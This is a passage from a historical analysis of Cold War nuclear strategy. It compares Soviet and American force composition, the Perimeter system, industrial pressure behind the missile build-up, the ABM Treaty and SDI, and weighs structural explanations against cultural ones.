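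The document also fits Surikov's story. Hines inferred that Akhromeev had rejected the trigger after becoming Chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and a disappointed official might well have been complaining about it a year later. Kataev's memory looks less reliable. He told Hines that the command missiles were operational by the middle or late 1970s and the trigger by the late 1970s, but the force table in his own papers shows no Perimeter missiles before 1984. A 2012 West Hawaii Today article on the career of Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, says the system went on duty in 1985.

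In most later descriptions, a person makes the final decision to launch. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book on the subject. According to Hoffman, duty officers in a deep bunker could launch the command missiles if the leadership had given permission in advance, instruments had detected nuclear explosions, and all communications had failed. In a Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summary of a 2009 magazine investigation, the decision also belongs to a man in a bunker. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated in the fully automatic mode, though he does not know how much freedom the officers had. Yarynich's obituarist called the system partially automatic, which is probably the fairest description.

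Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts the country to retaliate after his death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But Moscow never explained its command procedures to Washington, so the system gave the Americans no added reason to refrain from a strike on the leadership. Soviet planners worried more about their ability to respond than about what the enemy knew of it.

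### Did technology drive the change?

Soviet policy broadly followed technical change. Pre-emption lost favor as missiles became quicker to launch, silos became stronger and communications improved. However, the 1969 meeting came before most of the equipment that made retaliation practical. The first strongly protected missiles entered service in 1974, and the command missiles about ten years after that. Engineers had made a survivable force possible by 1969, but the leaders still had to decide that they wanted one.

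Grechko's role makes the two theories hard to separate. He favoured striking first partly because the silos were weak, and this preference helped keep them weak, so silo strength was not a purely material fact. But he did not create the original problem. The first missiles would have needed hours of preparation under any minister because of their fuel and design, so the technical explanation is enough for the years before 1967.

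By then, the United States had shown that much stronger silos were possible, and Grechko's resistance probably delayed the Soviet Union somewhat. Eight years passed between the 1966 decision to develop reinforced launchers and the first deployments, although design and construction would have taken several years anyway. Strategic culture predicts this kind of delay, but a tight budget and a stubborn minister could also have caused it. Snyder's definition of strategic culture requires a belief shared by a whole professional community. Other officers did share Grechko's dislike of waiting, but they also shared his doubts about the equipment. Kalashnikov was still dissatisfied with the communications in 1993, so historians cannot tell whether officers would have kept their preference once they had a system they trusted.

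The strength of the silos is a better test of Grechko's importance. If his outlook had been the main obstacle, silo protection should have improved quickly after he died in 1976. According to Kataev's papers, 41 percent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 psi in 1979. The proportion was still 41 percent in 1985, although Ustinov, who had argued for stronger silos since the 1960s, had run the defense ministry for eight years before a successor took over.

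## Missile forces: similar totals, different composition

In 1990, in preparation for the START I arms reduction treaty of July 1991, the American and Soviet governments exchanged inventories of their strategic weapons as of 1 September. Each government declared its own forces, so the figures do not depend on one country's estimates of the other. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 10,563 American warheads and 10,271 Soviet ones, a gap of less than 3 percent. But the United States had 55 percent of its warheads on submarines, while the Soviet Union had 64 percent on land-based missiles.

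Structural convergence predicts the similar totals, while strategic culture predicts that each country would favour its own kind of weapon. To judge how much credit each theory deserves, it helps to know when and why the differences appeared.

### Measuring the difference

A simple measure of the difference in composition is

D = ½ (|L₁ − L₂| + |S₁ − S₂| + |B₁ − B₂|)

where L, S and B are the percentages of each side's warheads on land missiles, submarines and bombers. D is 0 if the two forces have the same composition and 100 if they have nothing in common. In September 1990 the gaps were 41, 27 and 14 points, which add up to 82, so D was 41. One country would have had to move 41 percent of its warheads to other carriers to match the other.

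The best consistent figures for earlier years come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, a study by Norris, Arkin and Cochran for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The study estimates how many weapons each force could carry at the end of each year. Each pair in the table lists the American share first.

| Date | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Land missiles (%) | Submarines (%) | Bombers (%) | D |
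|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4,251 | 829 | 20 / 27 | 9 / 9 | 71 / 64 | 7 |
| 1970 | 4,960 | 2,216 | 25 / 61 | 13 / 13 | 62 / 26 | 36 |
| 1980 | 10,608 | 7,480 | 20 / 67 | 46 / 26 | 34 / 8 | 47 |
| 1987 | 13,002 | 10,442 | 18 / 62 | 43 / 30 | 39 / 8 | 44 |
| 1990 (treaty count) | 10,563 | 10,271 | 23 / 64 | 55 / 27 | 22 / 8 | 41 |

In 1965 the United States had five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but both countries relied mainly on bombers. As the totals converged, the Soviet Union moved to land missiles in the late 1960s and kept about three-fifths of its warheads on them from then on, while the United States shifted much of its force from bombers to submarines. Soviet reliance on land missiles was therefore quite new in 1970, which makes it harder to explain by old national habits. A defender of the cultural theory could reply that the Soviet Union had too few missiles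 before then to show a preference.

The result also depends on counting warheads. If D is calculated from the numbers of missiles and bombers instead, it falls from 24 in 1970 to 12 in 1980, so by that measure the two forces were becoming more alike. The Soviet Union had more submarine missiles than the United States in 1980, 990 to 592, but most of the Soviet missiles carried few warheads. In 1990, according to launcher counts in Air & Space Forces Magazine, an American submarine missile carried between eight and nine warheads on average and a Soviet one carried three. For land-based missiles, the Soviet average was nearly five and the American average was about two and a half.

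### Treaty counts and real loadings

The treaty's counting rules understated how many weapons bombers could carry. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran 1997) estimates that an American bomber on alert carried about 22 weapons on average. A bomber with cruise missiles counted as a fixed number of warheads, which could be lower than the number it was equipped to carry, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, an official American commentary. The uncounted weapons were mostly American, because the Soviet bomber force was small. Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989* estimates that American bombers had 4,885 weapons at the end of 1989, about twice the treaty figure for the following September.

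Some counting rules misstated the number of Soviet warheads. The negotiators agreed to count the SS-N-18, a submarine missile that could carry seven warheads, as having three. They overcounted the SS-18, the largest Soviet land missile, by counting all 308 of them at ten warheads each. The Kataev papers that Podvig published show that 30 of these missiles carried a single very large warhead.

None of this removes the gap in composition. D rises from 41 to about 45 if the estimated American loadings for 1989 replace the treaty count. If every SS-N-18 also had seven warheads, D falls to about 40. The totals are further apart in Norris and Cochran's estimates for the end of 1989, which give 12,477 American warheads and 11,540 Soviet ones, an American lead of 8 percent.

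Published totals for the same year can differ too. The Pentagon's figures for the start of 1980, about 9,200 American warheads and 6,000 Soviet ones, are well below the table's estimates for the end of that year. The Soviet force grew during 1980, but Norris and colleagues also think the Pentagon published low figures for both sides to protect intelligence sources and the details of its war plans.

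### Why the Soviet Union relied on land missiles

Burr and Savranskaya report that former Soviet officials gave two practical reasons for building heavy land missiles, which Washington considered destabilising: the missiles were cheaper to make, and Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines. Soviet submarines had to reach the open ocean through ice or through waters that NATO watched. American submarines sailed from open coasts and, until the early 1990s, from an allied harbour at Holy Loch in Scotland. These causes are structural, since any government in Moscow would have faced the same geography.

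Geography is at most a partial explanation, though, because the Soviet Union did build a large submarine force, with around 60 missile submarines when the United States had 25 to 30. But it kept only 15 to 20 percent of them at sea, compared with 60 to 65 percent of the American ones. Some of the others stood ready in port with missiles that could reach the United States from the dock, so the navy had less reason to send them out. Poor access to the sea may explain why so few were on patrol, but not why each missile carried so few warheads.

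Technology helps explain the difference in composition. Soviet engineers were good at building large liquid-fuelled rockets, which could lift many warheads from a silo. They had more trouble with solid fuel, which is safer and more convenient on a submarine. According to Kataev's papers, the Soviet Union never had more than 60 solid-fuelled long-range missiles on land before 1985. It is hard to call this a purely material cause, because a country gets better at the technologies it funds.

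The best candidates for a cultural cause are the traditions of the armed services. The United States came out of the Second World War with a powerful bomber force, and by 1957 it had 1,605 strategic bombers to the Soviet Union's 28. The Soviet rocket forces recruited some of their officers from the artillery. Hines found in Soviet military journals that as late as the early 1970s some commanders thought of nuclear weapons as "super-artillery" for supporting infantry and tanks. This artillery tradition fits a preference for missiles over bombers, but not a preference for *intercontinental* missiles, which are of little use to an infantry division.

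The two forces differed more in daily readiness than in their inventories. American warheads on alert were spread almost evenly over the three kinds of carrier, while roughly 85 percent of the Soviet ones were on land, which gives a D of more than 50. The United States kept about 30 percent of its bombers on alert. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its land missiles on alert but none of its bombers because, according to Norris and Cochran, it expected to have time to launch or disperse them. Keeping no bombers on alert is surprising if the memory of June 1941 governed Soviet planning, since an air force that feared another surprise attack should not have counted on having time. But the land missiles may have made alert bombers unnecessary.

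The reasons the Soviet Union kept most of its missile force on land are hard to separate. By the early 1970s it had dug about 1,400 silos, and the cheapest way to add warheads was to put better missiles in them. Podvig found that the cost of converting silos influenced which new missiles were chosen and how many were deployed. The original decision to dig so many silos could have come from geography, cost or an artilleryman's preference, but by then the existing silos were enough to keep the force on land. A service's tradition is also hard to distinguish from its interest in a larger budget, since a rocket officer who believed in land missiles would have asked for the same things as one who wanted more money for his service or a promotion for himself.

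### Multiple warheads and the search for superiority

The rapid growth of both arsenals in the 1970s came mainly from *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs), warheads that share one missile but can strike separate targets. The United States put its first missiles with MIRVs on alert in August 1970 and sent them to sea in March 1971. It had 656 submarine missiles throughout the decade, but the warheads on them increased from 656 in 1970 to 5,120 in 1978. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974. By 1980 it had increased the warheads on its land missiles from 1,587 to about 5,000 while reducing the number of missiles.

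Hines's witnesses described the Soviet programme as a response to the American one, and Soviet research as mostly reactive and imitative. The clearest example is the Buran space shuttle, which was not part of the missile force. The Soviet Union built it over the objections of its Defence Ministry because officials wrongly assumed that the American shuttle was a military system. Waltz expected states to copy successful rivals without necessarily understanding them, and Buran shows that they may also copy something with no military use.

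The Soviet leadership kept competing after it reached parity. Tsygichko believed that the leadership set out to gain superiority in the early 1970s, with support from the commission that ran the defence industry, and made parity official policy only after 1985. Hines concluded from the interviews that Soviet strategists thought the nuclear balance was stable only when one side was clearly ahead, and that they felt secure only if that side was their own. They had technical grounds for distrusting equal numbers. Kataev said the Soviets estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

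American officials disagreed at the time about whether Soviet leaders accepted parity. Harold Brown thought they did, because neither side could gain much from extra weapons. Brzezinski thought they did not, because they believed that one side was always ahead or moving ahead. The interviews support Brzezinski, but the belief he described may not have been uniquely Soviet. The United States already had a secure second-strike force in 1970, and it more than doubled its warheads over the next decade. Waltz later argued that a secure retaliatory force should weaken the pressure to compete, but this does not fit either country's behavior in the 1970s.

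Soviet planners set a limit on the build-up. Podvig found that in the late 1960s and early 1970s they planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s, and to hold that level for the rest of the decade. The Soviet Union had about 6,270 in 1983 and declared 6,612 in 1990, so it followed the plan closely. This is hard to reconcile with Hines's judgement that Moscow would probably have continued building even if the Americans had held back. The plan gave the Soviet Union about three times as many warheads on land as the United States, but not a lead in the total. The superiority the witnesses remembered may have been this lead on land.

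### The power of the missile industry

Podvig concluded that the build-up owed more to the inertia of the defence industry, and to the lack of any means of restraining it, than to a plan to overtake the United States. The witnesses explained how the industry had gained so much power. From 1965 the government divided defence production among eight to ten ministries, each equal in rank to the Defence Ministry, and these came to control most of the technical information. Khrushchev had often cancelled weapons early in development, but Brezhnev, who had risen through the defence industry, disliked disappointing anyone. General Nikolai Kravets, who spent 30 years in the rocket forces, said that at one point the country was developing 12 intercontinental missiles.

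Soviet design bureaus competed to build missiles for the same missions, and the leadership often bought all of them. In 1969, for example, it approved designs by both Chelomei and Iangel. Podvig found that the leadership chose the three main MIRVed missiles of the 1970s largely to satisfy the bureaus and to save money on silos. By 1990 the Soviet Union had seven types of land-based missile in service and the United States had three. Burr and Savranskaya report that industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, including some that operational commanders did not want. When officials proposed making fewer missiles, industry leaders objected that workers would lose their jobs.

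In 1976 the industrialist Dmitrii Ustinov became Defence Minister. General Gareev said the officers felt they "had been taken over by the enemy". Marshal Ogarkov, the Chief of the General Staff, wanted to cut spending on infantry, civil defence and aircraft carriers and buy modern precision weapons with the savings. He and Ustinov were in open conflict by 1984, when Ogarkov lost his post.

Burr and Savranskaya think Marshall doubted that the industrialists had this much power, but the memorandum they cite did not specify which part of the study he found incomplete. There are good reasons for doubt. Until 1976 the Defence Minister, Marshal Grechko, wanted large numbers of missiles too. Because the military and the factories wanted much the same thing in those years, the size of the force cannot show which of them was in charge. Retired officers also had an obvious motive for blaming civilians,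 but Hines answers that industrialists, too, told him the military usually lost these disputes.

The force levelled off after 1983, which is another difficulty, because manufacturers that only wanted to keep producing should have pushed the total higher. But they may not have needed a larger force to stay in production. The Soviet Union began replacing its first MIRVed missiles with improved versions in 1979, only four or five years after they had entered service, so production could continue while the number of missiles stayed at about 1,400. If so, industrial pressure would explain the variety and rapid turnover of Soviet missiles better than their total number.

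### Inferring intentions from missiles

American analysts knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had but were much less successful at working out why. In the foreword to Steury's *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996), a collection of declassified intelligence estimates, the CIA's chief historian, Kay Oliver, writes that the evidence on current Soviet forces was more solid than the projections. The highest official projection in 1974 was 14,000 warheads on Soviet land missiles by the mid-1980s. In 1981 and 1982 analysts still expected about 10,000 by 1988, assuming Moscow would ignore the SALT II treaty's limits. They had extrapolated the growth of the 1970s without knowing that the Soviet plan had an end point.

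They also used that growth as evidence of intent. The official estimate of 1977 noted that the Soviet programme had not slowed after achieving a secure deterrent and rough equality, and it attributed to Moscow the aim of fighting and winning a nuclear war. Analysts who reasoned this way assumed that Soviet generals decided what they needed and the factories supplied it, roughly as in the United States. Hines thought that most analysts never examined this assumption. It was a case of mirror imaging. Team B had accused the official estimators of mirror imaging, but it made the same mistake when it treated the scale of the build-up as a sign of what Soviet leaders wanted.

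A large missile force could have come from a hope of victory, a fear of falling behind or a factory's need for orders, so analysts could not infer the motive from its size alone. Podvig's method is better because he looked at what the Soviet Union prioritized when it had to choose. It redesigned its missiles' electronics to withstand radiation, although the new components were less reliable and performed worse. It kept working on mobile missiles through years of technical failures. In the late 1970s it considered deploying guided warheads, which would have been much more accurate, but none of the missiles it deployed in that period carried them. Podvig infers that it cared more about surviving an attack than about destroying American silos.

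Podvig's evidence has limits, since most of it comes from one official's papers and a force that can survive an attack is also useful for fighting a long war. Soviet missiles did become more accurate, with the typical miss falling from about 700 metres in the mid-1970s to about 400 in the early 1980s. But the capability that worried Washington most was the destruction of American silos. In 1981 American intelligence thought Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80 percent of them by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that the missiles barely reached that level in 1991.

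The mistake also affected American forces. The supposed threat to the silos helped justify two new, very accurate missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident II. Soviet production thus put competitive pressure on the United States, even if much of it had little to do with Soviet strategy. Soviet officials in turn took the MX as a sign that Washington was preparing a first strike.

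## Missile defence and the arms treaties, 1967 to 1991

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each made the unusual promise not to defend its territory against the other's long-range missiles. Many Americans took the treaty as proof that Moscow had accepted mutual vulnerability. If they were right, it is strong evidence that the two doctrines converged. But in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had told President Lyndon Johnson that missile defences were not the problem. When President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield over the whole United States in 1983, Soviet diplomats argued against it.

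### Glassboro

President Lyndon Johnson met Alexei Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one for the United States, but McNamara did not. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) lists missile defence among five issues that he and the Chiefs had failed to settle by December 1966. Johnson had delayed authorising a full system so that he could first seek an agreement with Moscow.

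McNamara's case against defences came from the arms control theory of the early 1960s. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025) traces it to a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first. They worried that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the "ragged" retaliation that follows a successful first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and one side can shoot down 200 warheads. If the enemy fires everything first, 800 warheads get through. If the side with the defence strikes first and destroys 79 percent of the enemy's missiles, the enemy can retaliate with only 210 warheads, and 10 get through.

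*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary by Benjamin Read, is the American record of the meeting. Kosygin told Johnson that the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons was the cause of tension. Over lunch, McNamara urged limits on both offence and defence. Kosygin answered as if McNamara had proposed to limit only defences, and said he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race. McNamara replied that this was what he meant. That afternoon Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin considered this a commercial approach to the question. Two days later he said that talks on military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War continued.

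Kosygin's main demand was that any talks should cover offensive weapons, which the Americans had already accepted. He disliked the idea of leaving people undefended because defending them cost more, but he was objecting to McNamara's reasoning and never refused a treaty. These facts count against the usual account, in which McNamara explained deterrence and Kosygin failed to understand it. A National Security Archive (2021) caption to a photograph of the lunch, for example, calls Kosygin "bemused".

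An American diplomat in Moscow was puzzled enough to ask Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, about it. He described their talk in a letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 4 August 1967, published by the National Security Archive. Dobrynin thought there had been a misunderstanding. He said it was hard for a diplomat to win this argument because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that he could not dispute. The American took the opponents to be the Soviet military, and gathered that the government had debated the question at length. Dobrynin also thought it was a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, at a lunch that broke up before he finished.

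In the summer of 1967 the American and Soviet governments were each divided over missile defence, which soldiers in both countries favoured. McNamara gave way in September and announced a limited defence against China's small nuclear force.

### From Glassboro to the treaty

Moscow agreed in 1968 to hold talks, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. By the end of 1970 the Soviets were proposing a treaty on missile defences alone, which Kosygin had accused the Americans of wanting. The Nixon administration refused to sign one without limits on offensive missiles.

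The Soviet Union wanted to stop Safeguard, a system the United States had begun building to protect its missile silos, and the United States wanted to stop the rapid Soviet build-up of land-based missiles. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on defences along with some limits on offence. A year later they signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead.

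The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. In the example above, 100 perfect interceptors would still let 110 of the 210 retaliating warheads through. The treaty also banned developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union used its allowance to defend Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but closed the site soon after completing it.

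### Four explanations of the treaty

Garthoff took the treaty at face value. As Hines reports his view, Soviet political and military leaders considered a balance based on mutual deterrence basically stable and the best way to avoid nuclear war. Other analysts think Moscow feared losing a race in defences. American radars and computers were better, and a national system would have cost an enormous amount. Adler gives much of the credit for the treaty to American and Soviet scientists who met with each other, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes a related case in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Another possibility is that the two governments shared no belief at all and the treaty happened to give each of them something it wanted.

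All four explanations predict a signature, so the signature is not evidence for any one of them over the others. The best evidence for Garthoff's explanation would be internal Soviet papers that treated the country's own vulnerability as worth preserving, or cuts in air defences and shelters, since a government that has accepted vulnerability has little reason to keep them. If Moscow was afraid of American technology, it should have changed its mind when Washington started to fund a system, and lost interest in limits whenever it expected to catch up. Testing the argument about scientists requires names and dates that show who heard the idea, which officials he told, and whether they acted on it before they had other reasons to. If convenience was enough, the two governments should have had different private motives and soon quarrelled over what they had signed.

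Historians can apply these tests only partly without the Politburo's papers. Soviet spending is hard to reconcile with the view that Moscow had accepted vulnerability, since it kept paying for air defences and shelters after 1972. Fear of American technology fits the timing much better. Moscow agreed to talks after McNamara had announced an American missile defence system, and it pressed for a treaty on defences alone after the Senate had approved Safeguard by a single vote in August 1969.

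The Defence Council's choice of survivable missiles in July 1969 may also have given Moscow a new reason to want American missile defences kept small. The choice meant relying on retaliation, and missile defences are most effective against a retaliatory strike. No witness made this connection to Hines, but the two policies are consistent, and the Council met four months before the talks opened. The connection would mean that Moscow wanted the United States to stay vulnerable, a much easier position to adopt than welcoming its own vulnerability.

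The scientists had presented the idea three years before Glassboro. In early 1964 two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued against missile defence at a conference in India of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised smaller meetings with Soviet scientists through the rest of the decade, and in 1967, according to the National Security Archive, he was describing mutual deterrence as an "unpleasant code by which to live" that had nevertheless worked. Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro shows that the argument had still not persuaded the prime minister. Dobrynin's account of a long debate suggests that it had supporters in Moscow by then, though he did not say who they were or where they had encountered it. Adler and Evangelista also disagree about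 when Soviet leaders learned the lesson. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, cites Adler among those who think it produced the first arms treaties, and Evangelista for the view that Soviet leaders learned it only under Mikhail Gorbachev.

This evidence best supports the view that Moscow wanted a treaty because of American programmes and the cost of matching them, and that scientists may have given it a respectable argument for one. The contacts probably did more to make a treaty possible than to make it desirable, since a government that wants to stop a rival's weapon still needs terms to propose.

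### Vulnerability as a fact

Hines's Soviet witnesses knew that both countries were vulnerable but did not think this desirable. Americans often failed to distinguish recognising vulnerability from approving of it. Marshal Akhromeev said that the Soviet Union had accepted nuclear deterrence by the late 1960s. But Hines found that Soviet strategists never examined mutual assured destruction as a condition they should accept, let alone pursue.

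General Danilevich considered assured destruction a theoretical conclusion, because nobody could guarantee that the retaliatory strike would be launched. If war were arithmetic, he said, the stronger side would only have to announce a two-to-one advantage and ask for a surrender. An officer who doubted that his own side could retaliate had no reason to regard the balance as stable, and so had a strong incentive to keep improving his side's ability to strike back.

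These men were soldiers and analysts, and most of them had no part in negotiating the treaty. According to Hines, Soviet diplomats, unlike the rocket officers, used the ordinary Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, for their own country's policy. An American who dealt only with diplomats could easily have thought that the Soviet government believed more of the theory than it did. The testimony also doesn't show what Brezhnev thought. He approved the treaty in the same year as the exercise that frightened him, and he may have welcomed any agreement that made war less likely without holding a theory about it.

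Milne goes further than the witnesses, arguing that most Soviet leaders believed until about 1980 that they could reduce the damage from a nuclear war to a tolerable level. For the 1970s she relies heavily on the same interviews, so her study does not independently confirm them. She also infers the leaders' beliefs partly from the growth of their missile force, which had other causes, including the factories' need for orders.

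### Did Washington accept it?

McNamara is the best American example of a believer in mutual deterrence. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) reports that he welcomed Soviet efforts to build a secure retaliatory force because he expected stability once both sides had one. His successors were less comfortable with this. President Nixon said in 1969 that the United States would never have superiority again, but his official criteria for an adequate force went beyond retaliation. *The Decline of Arms Control* (Pietrzyk, 1986) lists four: the force had to deter a surprise attack, give Moscow no reason to strike first in a crisis, defend against small or accidental attacks, and prevent the Soviet Union from gaining the ability to do considerably more damage to American cities than it would suffer in return. The last criterion would hardly matter to someone who thought any nuclear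 war was equally unacceptable.

Milne tested American beliefs by comparing the plans and weapons that presidents approved with earlier official calculations of the damage a nuclear war would cause. Since the early or middle 1960s, those calculations had shown that neither side could escape devastation, but she found that officials never reached a lasting consensus that this would continue. For example, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a meeting in May 1969, six months before the arms talks opened, that nobody would believe the United States had won if it lost 90 million people and the Soviet Union lost 110 million. But if the losses were five million and ten million, he thought the outcome "might be worth the effort".

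Less than two years after signing the ABM Treaty, Nixon approved the limited nuclear options that Kissinger had wanted. James Schlesinger later said the policy was "designed to blow away the idea of MAD", meaning mutual assured destruction. Schlesinger first told Congress that a Soviet strike on military targets might cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. After members objected, the Defense Department revised its estimates twice and arrived at 5 to 18 million.

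American officials who negotiated with Moscow were usually more willing to accept vulnerability than those who wrote the war plans. Cyrus Vance, President Carter's Secretary of State, called the idea of fighting a prolonged nuclear war "fallacious, and totally unrealistic". The White House and the Pentagon largely kept his department out of the drafting of PD-59, and his successor, Edmund Muskie, learned of the directive only after Carter had signed it. In Washington, as in Moscow, some officials signed treaties consistent with mutual vulnerability while others prepared to fight a nuclear war.

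Milne's definition makes it rather easy to find that a government rejected mutual vulnerability. She counts a government as accepting it only if the government expects the condition to last and seeks no way to reduce the damage. Harold Brown thought nobody could win a nuclear war and supported PD-59 because he feared that Soviet leaders disagreed. Milne records his reasoning fairly but still classes the policy as a denial, even though someone can believe that a nuclear war would be ruinous and still try to limit the damage.

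In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green disputes the theory, held by Waltz among others, that secure arsenals make further competition pointless. He asks why, if that were true, the superpowers competed so hard between 1969 and 1979. According to the review by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, he went through some 20,000 pages of American documents and concluded that leaders kept competing because they thought the balance was delicate and new technology might upset it. They wanted to protect their ability to retaliate and to gain bargaining power. Arms control was part of the competition. Washington had better technology but trouble getting money from Congress, so it used the treaties to limit the number of weapons but not their quality. Schlesinger told the British defence minister that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they were hard to verify.

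Green and Austin Long had argued earlier that American intelligence had become good at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, the forces that were supposed to be safe. If so, American officials had a factual reason to doubt that mutual vulnerability would last. Green and Long also argued that Soviet officials worried about this danger, which agrees with Danilevich's account of retaliation.

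Charles Glaser, a reviewer in Talmadge's roundtable, replied that the balance was sturdier than Green claims and that Green underestimates the military's influence on arms control policy. Green answered that the documents of three administrations show civilian leaders repeatedly making these choices. In another *Book Review Roundtable*, Scott Sagan also wanted Green to give more weight to organisations and bureaucracy. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *The Revolution That Failed*, points out that Green accepts that the Cold War ended without a major war, the theory's most important prediction.

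Green's evidence is stronger on what American leaders wanted from the treaties than on whether they expected to escape retaliation, because a government that believes war would be suicidal may still compete for many reasons. But the scale of the competition is hard to explain as caution. Pennie (1990), in *Analysis of Superpower Nuclear Strategy*, estimates that the number of American warheads able to survive a Soviet first strike rose fivefold between 1970 and 1986.

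### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme for a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included work on lasers and other space-based weapons. Milne describes an administration that had already decided it must be able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. In 1982 it had adopted a civil defence plan that, by the Pentagon's calculations, might cut American casualties from 80 million to 40 million. But Reagan himself had twice asked his advisers how to abolish nuclear weapons, and he hoped a shield might make them useless.

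Soviet diplomats replied with McNamara's argument. American missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos, and even an imperfect defence might stop whatever the Soviet Union could still fire after an American first strike. Cameron writes that Moscow defended the traditional idea of stability, based on mutual vulnerability, to restrain the American build-up. The Reagan administration also spoke of stability, but claimed that its new weapons and defences promoted it and that heavy Soviet missiles threatened it. In 1985 it announced a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty that would allow it to test space weapons based on new physical principles.

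The Soviet Union itself violated the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989. The radar was probably meant to fill a gap in the warning system, which would help the Soviet Union retaliate. But a government committed to the treaty on principle would presumably have paid for a legal site.

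This exchange of roles counts against the cultural explanation. If an inherited wish to protect the homeland had governed Soviet policy, Moscow should have welcomed more missile defence, especially since Reagan offered to share the technology. Each government's position broadly followed its technical prospects. Moscow was relaxed about defences in 1967, when it was building a system and the Americans were not, but hostile to them in 1970 and 1983, when the Americans looked likely to build better ones.

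McNamara is the exception. The United States also had the better technology in 1967, and the Joint Chiefs drew the obvious conclusion that it should build missile defences. McNamara opposed the Chiefs because he had a theory about what defences would do and thought the Soviet Union could cheaply offset them by adding missiles. An idea influenced policy in this case, although it was recent and half the American government rejected it.

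SDI never produced a working missile defence. In September 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to accept that nothing would be ready to deploy before his presidency ended. Congress and the Joint Chiefs moved money towards more modest projects. Soviet negotiators nevertheless spent years trying to stop the programme.

### What parity explains

The table gives the main positions in the four sets of talks. INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces and START for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

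| Talks | Soviet positions | American positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1969–72 | Count American weapons in Europe that can reach the Soviet Union; later, limit defences first | Limit offence and defence together | ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers |
| SALT II, 1972–79 | Compensation for American weapons in Europe and for British and French forces | Equal totals; in 1977, deep cuts | Equal ceilings on launchers, with 308 heavy Soviet missiles left in place; the Senate never approved it |
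| INF, 1981–87 | Count British and French missiles; no new American missiles in Europe | From 1981, no such missiles on either side | Both sides destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km |
| START I, 1982–91 | No deep cuts without limits on SDI | Cut heavy Soviet missiles | 6,000 counted warheads each, heavy missiles halved to 154, no limits on SDI |

Parity accounts for most of the movement towards agreement in the 1970s. Until the Soviet Union had a comparable force, the Americans had little reason to bargain over numbers, and agreeing to limits would have kept the Soviets behind. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev accepted equal ceilings and gave up his claim to compensation for American weapons in Europe. He could make these concessions because Soviet missiles with multiple warheads were just entering service. The SALT II ceilings were high enough to leave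 both sides' main programmes intact, as one would expect of equal rivals who wanted some predictability but did not trust each other.

In March 1977 President Carter proposed cutting the number of heavy Soviet missiles from 308 to 150, and Moscow rejected the whole package within days. In December 1987 Gorbachev agreed to almost the same American request, a limit of 154. The nuclear balance was roughly equal on both dates, so parity does not explain why the Soviet position changed.

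The INF Treaty, signed that month, shows the same change. The Soviet Union had walked out of the talks in 1983 when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. Now it agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles, including its SS-20s, while the United States destroyed about 850. It also dropped its demand to count British and French weapons, let American inspectors into its missile bases, and gave up the SS-23, which Soviet officers said had too short a range for the treaty to cover.

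### Gorbachev's new thinking

Gorbachev became General Secretary in March 1985. His "new thinking" started from the claim that a country could not make itself secure by making its rival insecure. Milne writes that this thinking discarded the official belief in victory and made preventing war the main purpose of Soviet military doctrine. Rod McDaniel, who served on the National Security Council staff, told Hines that Reagan believed the Soviet Union had rejected parity until Gorbachev changed its position.

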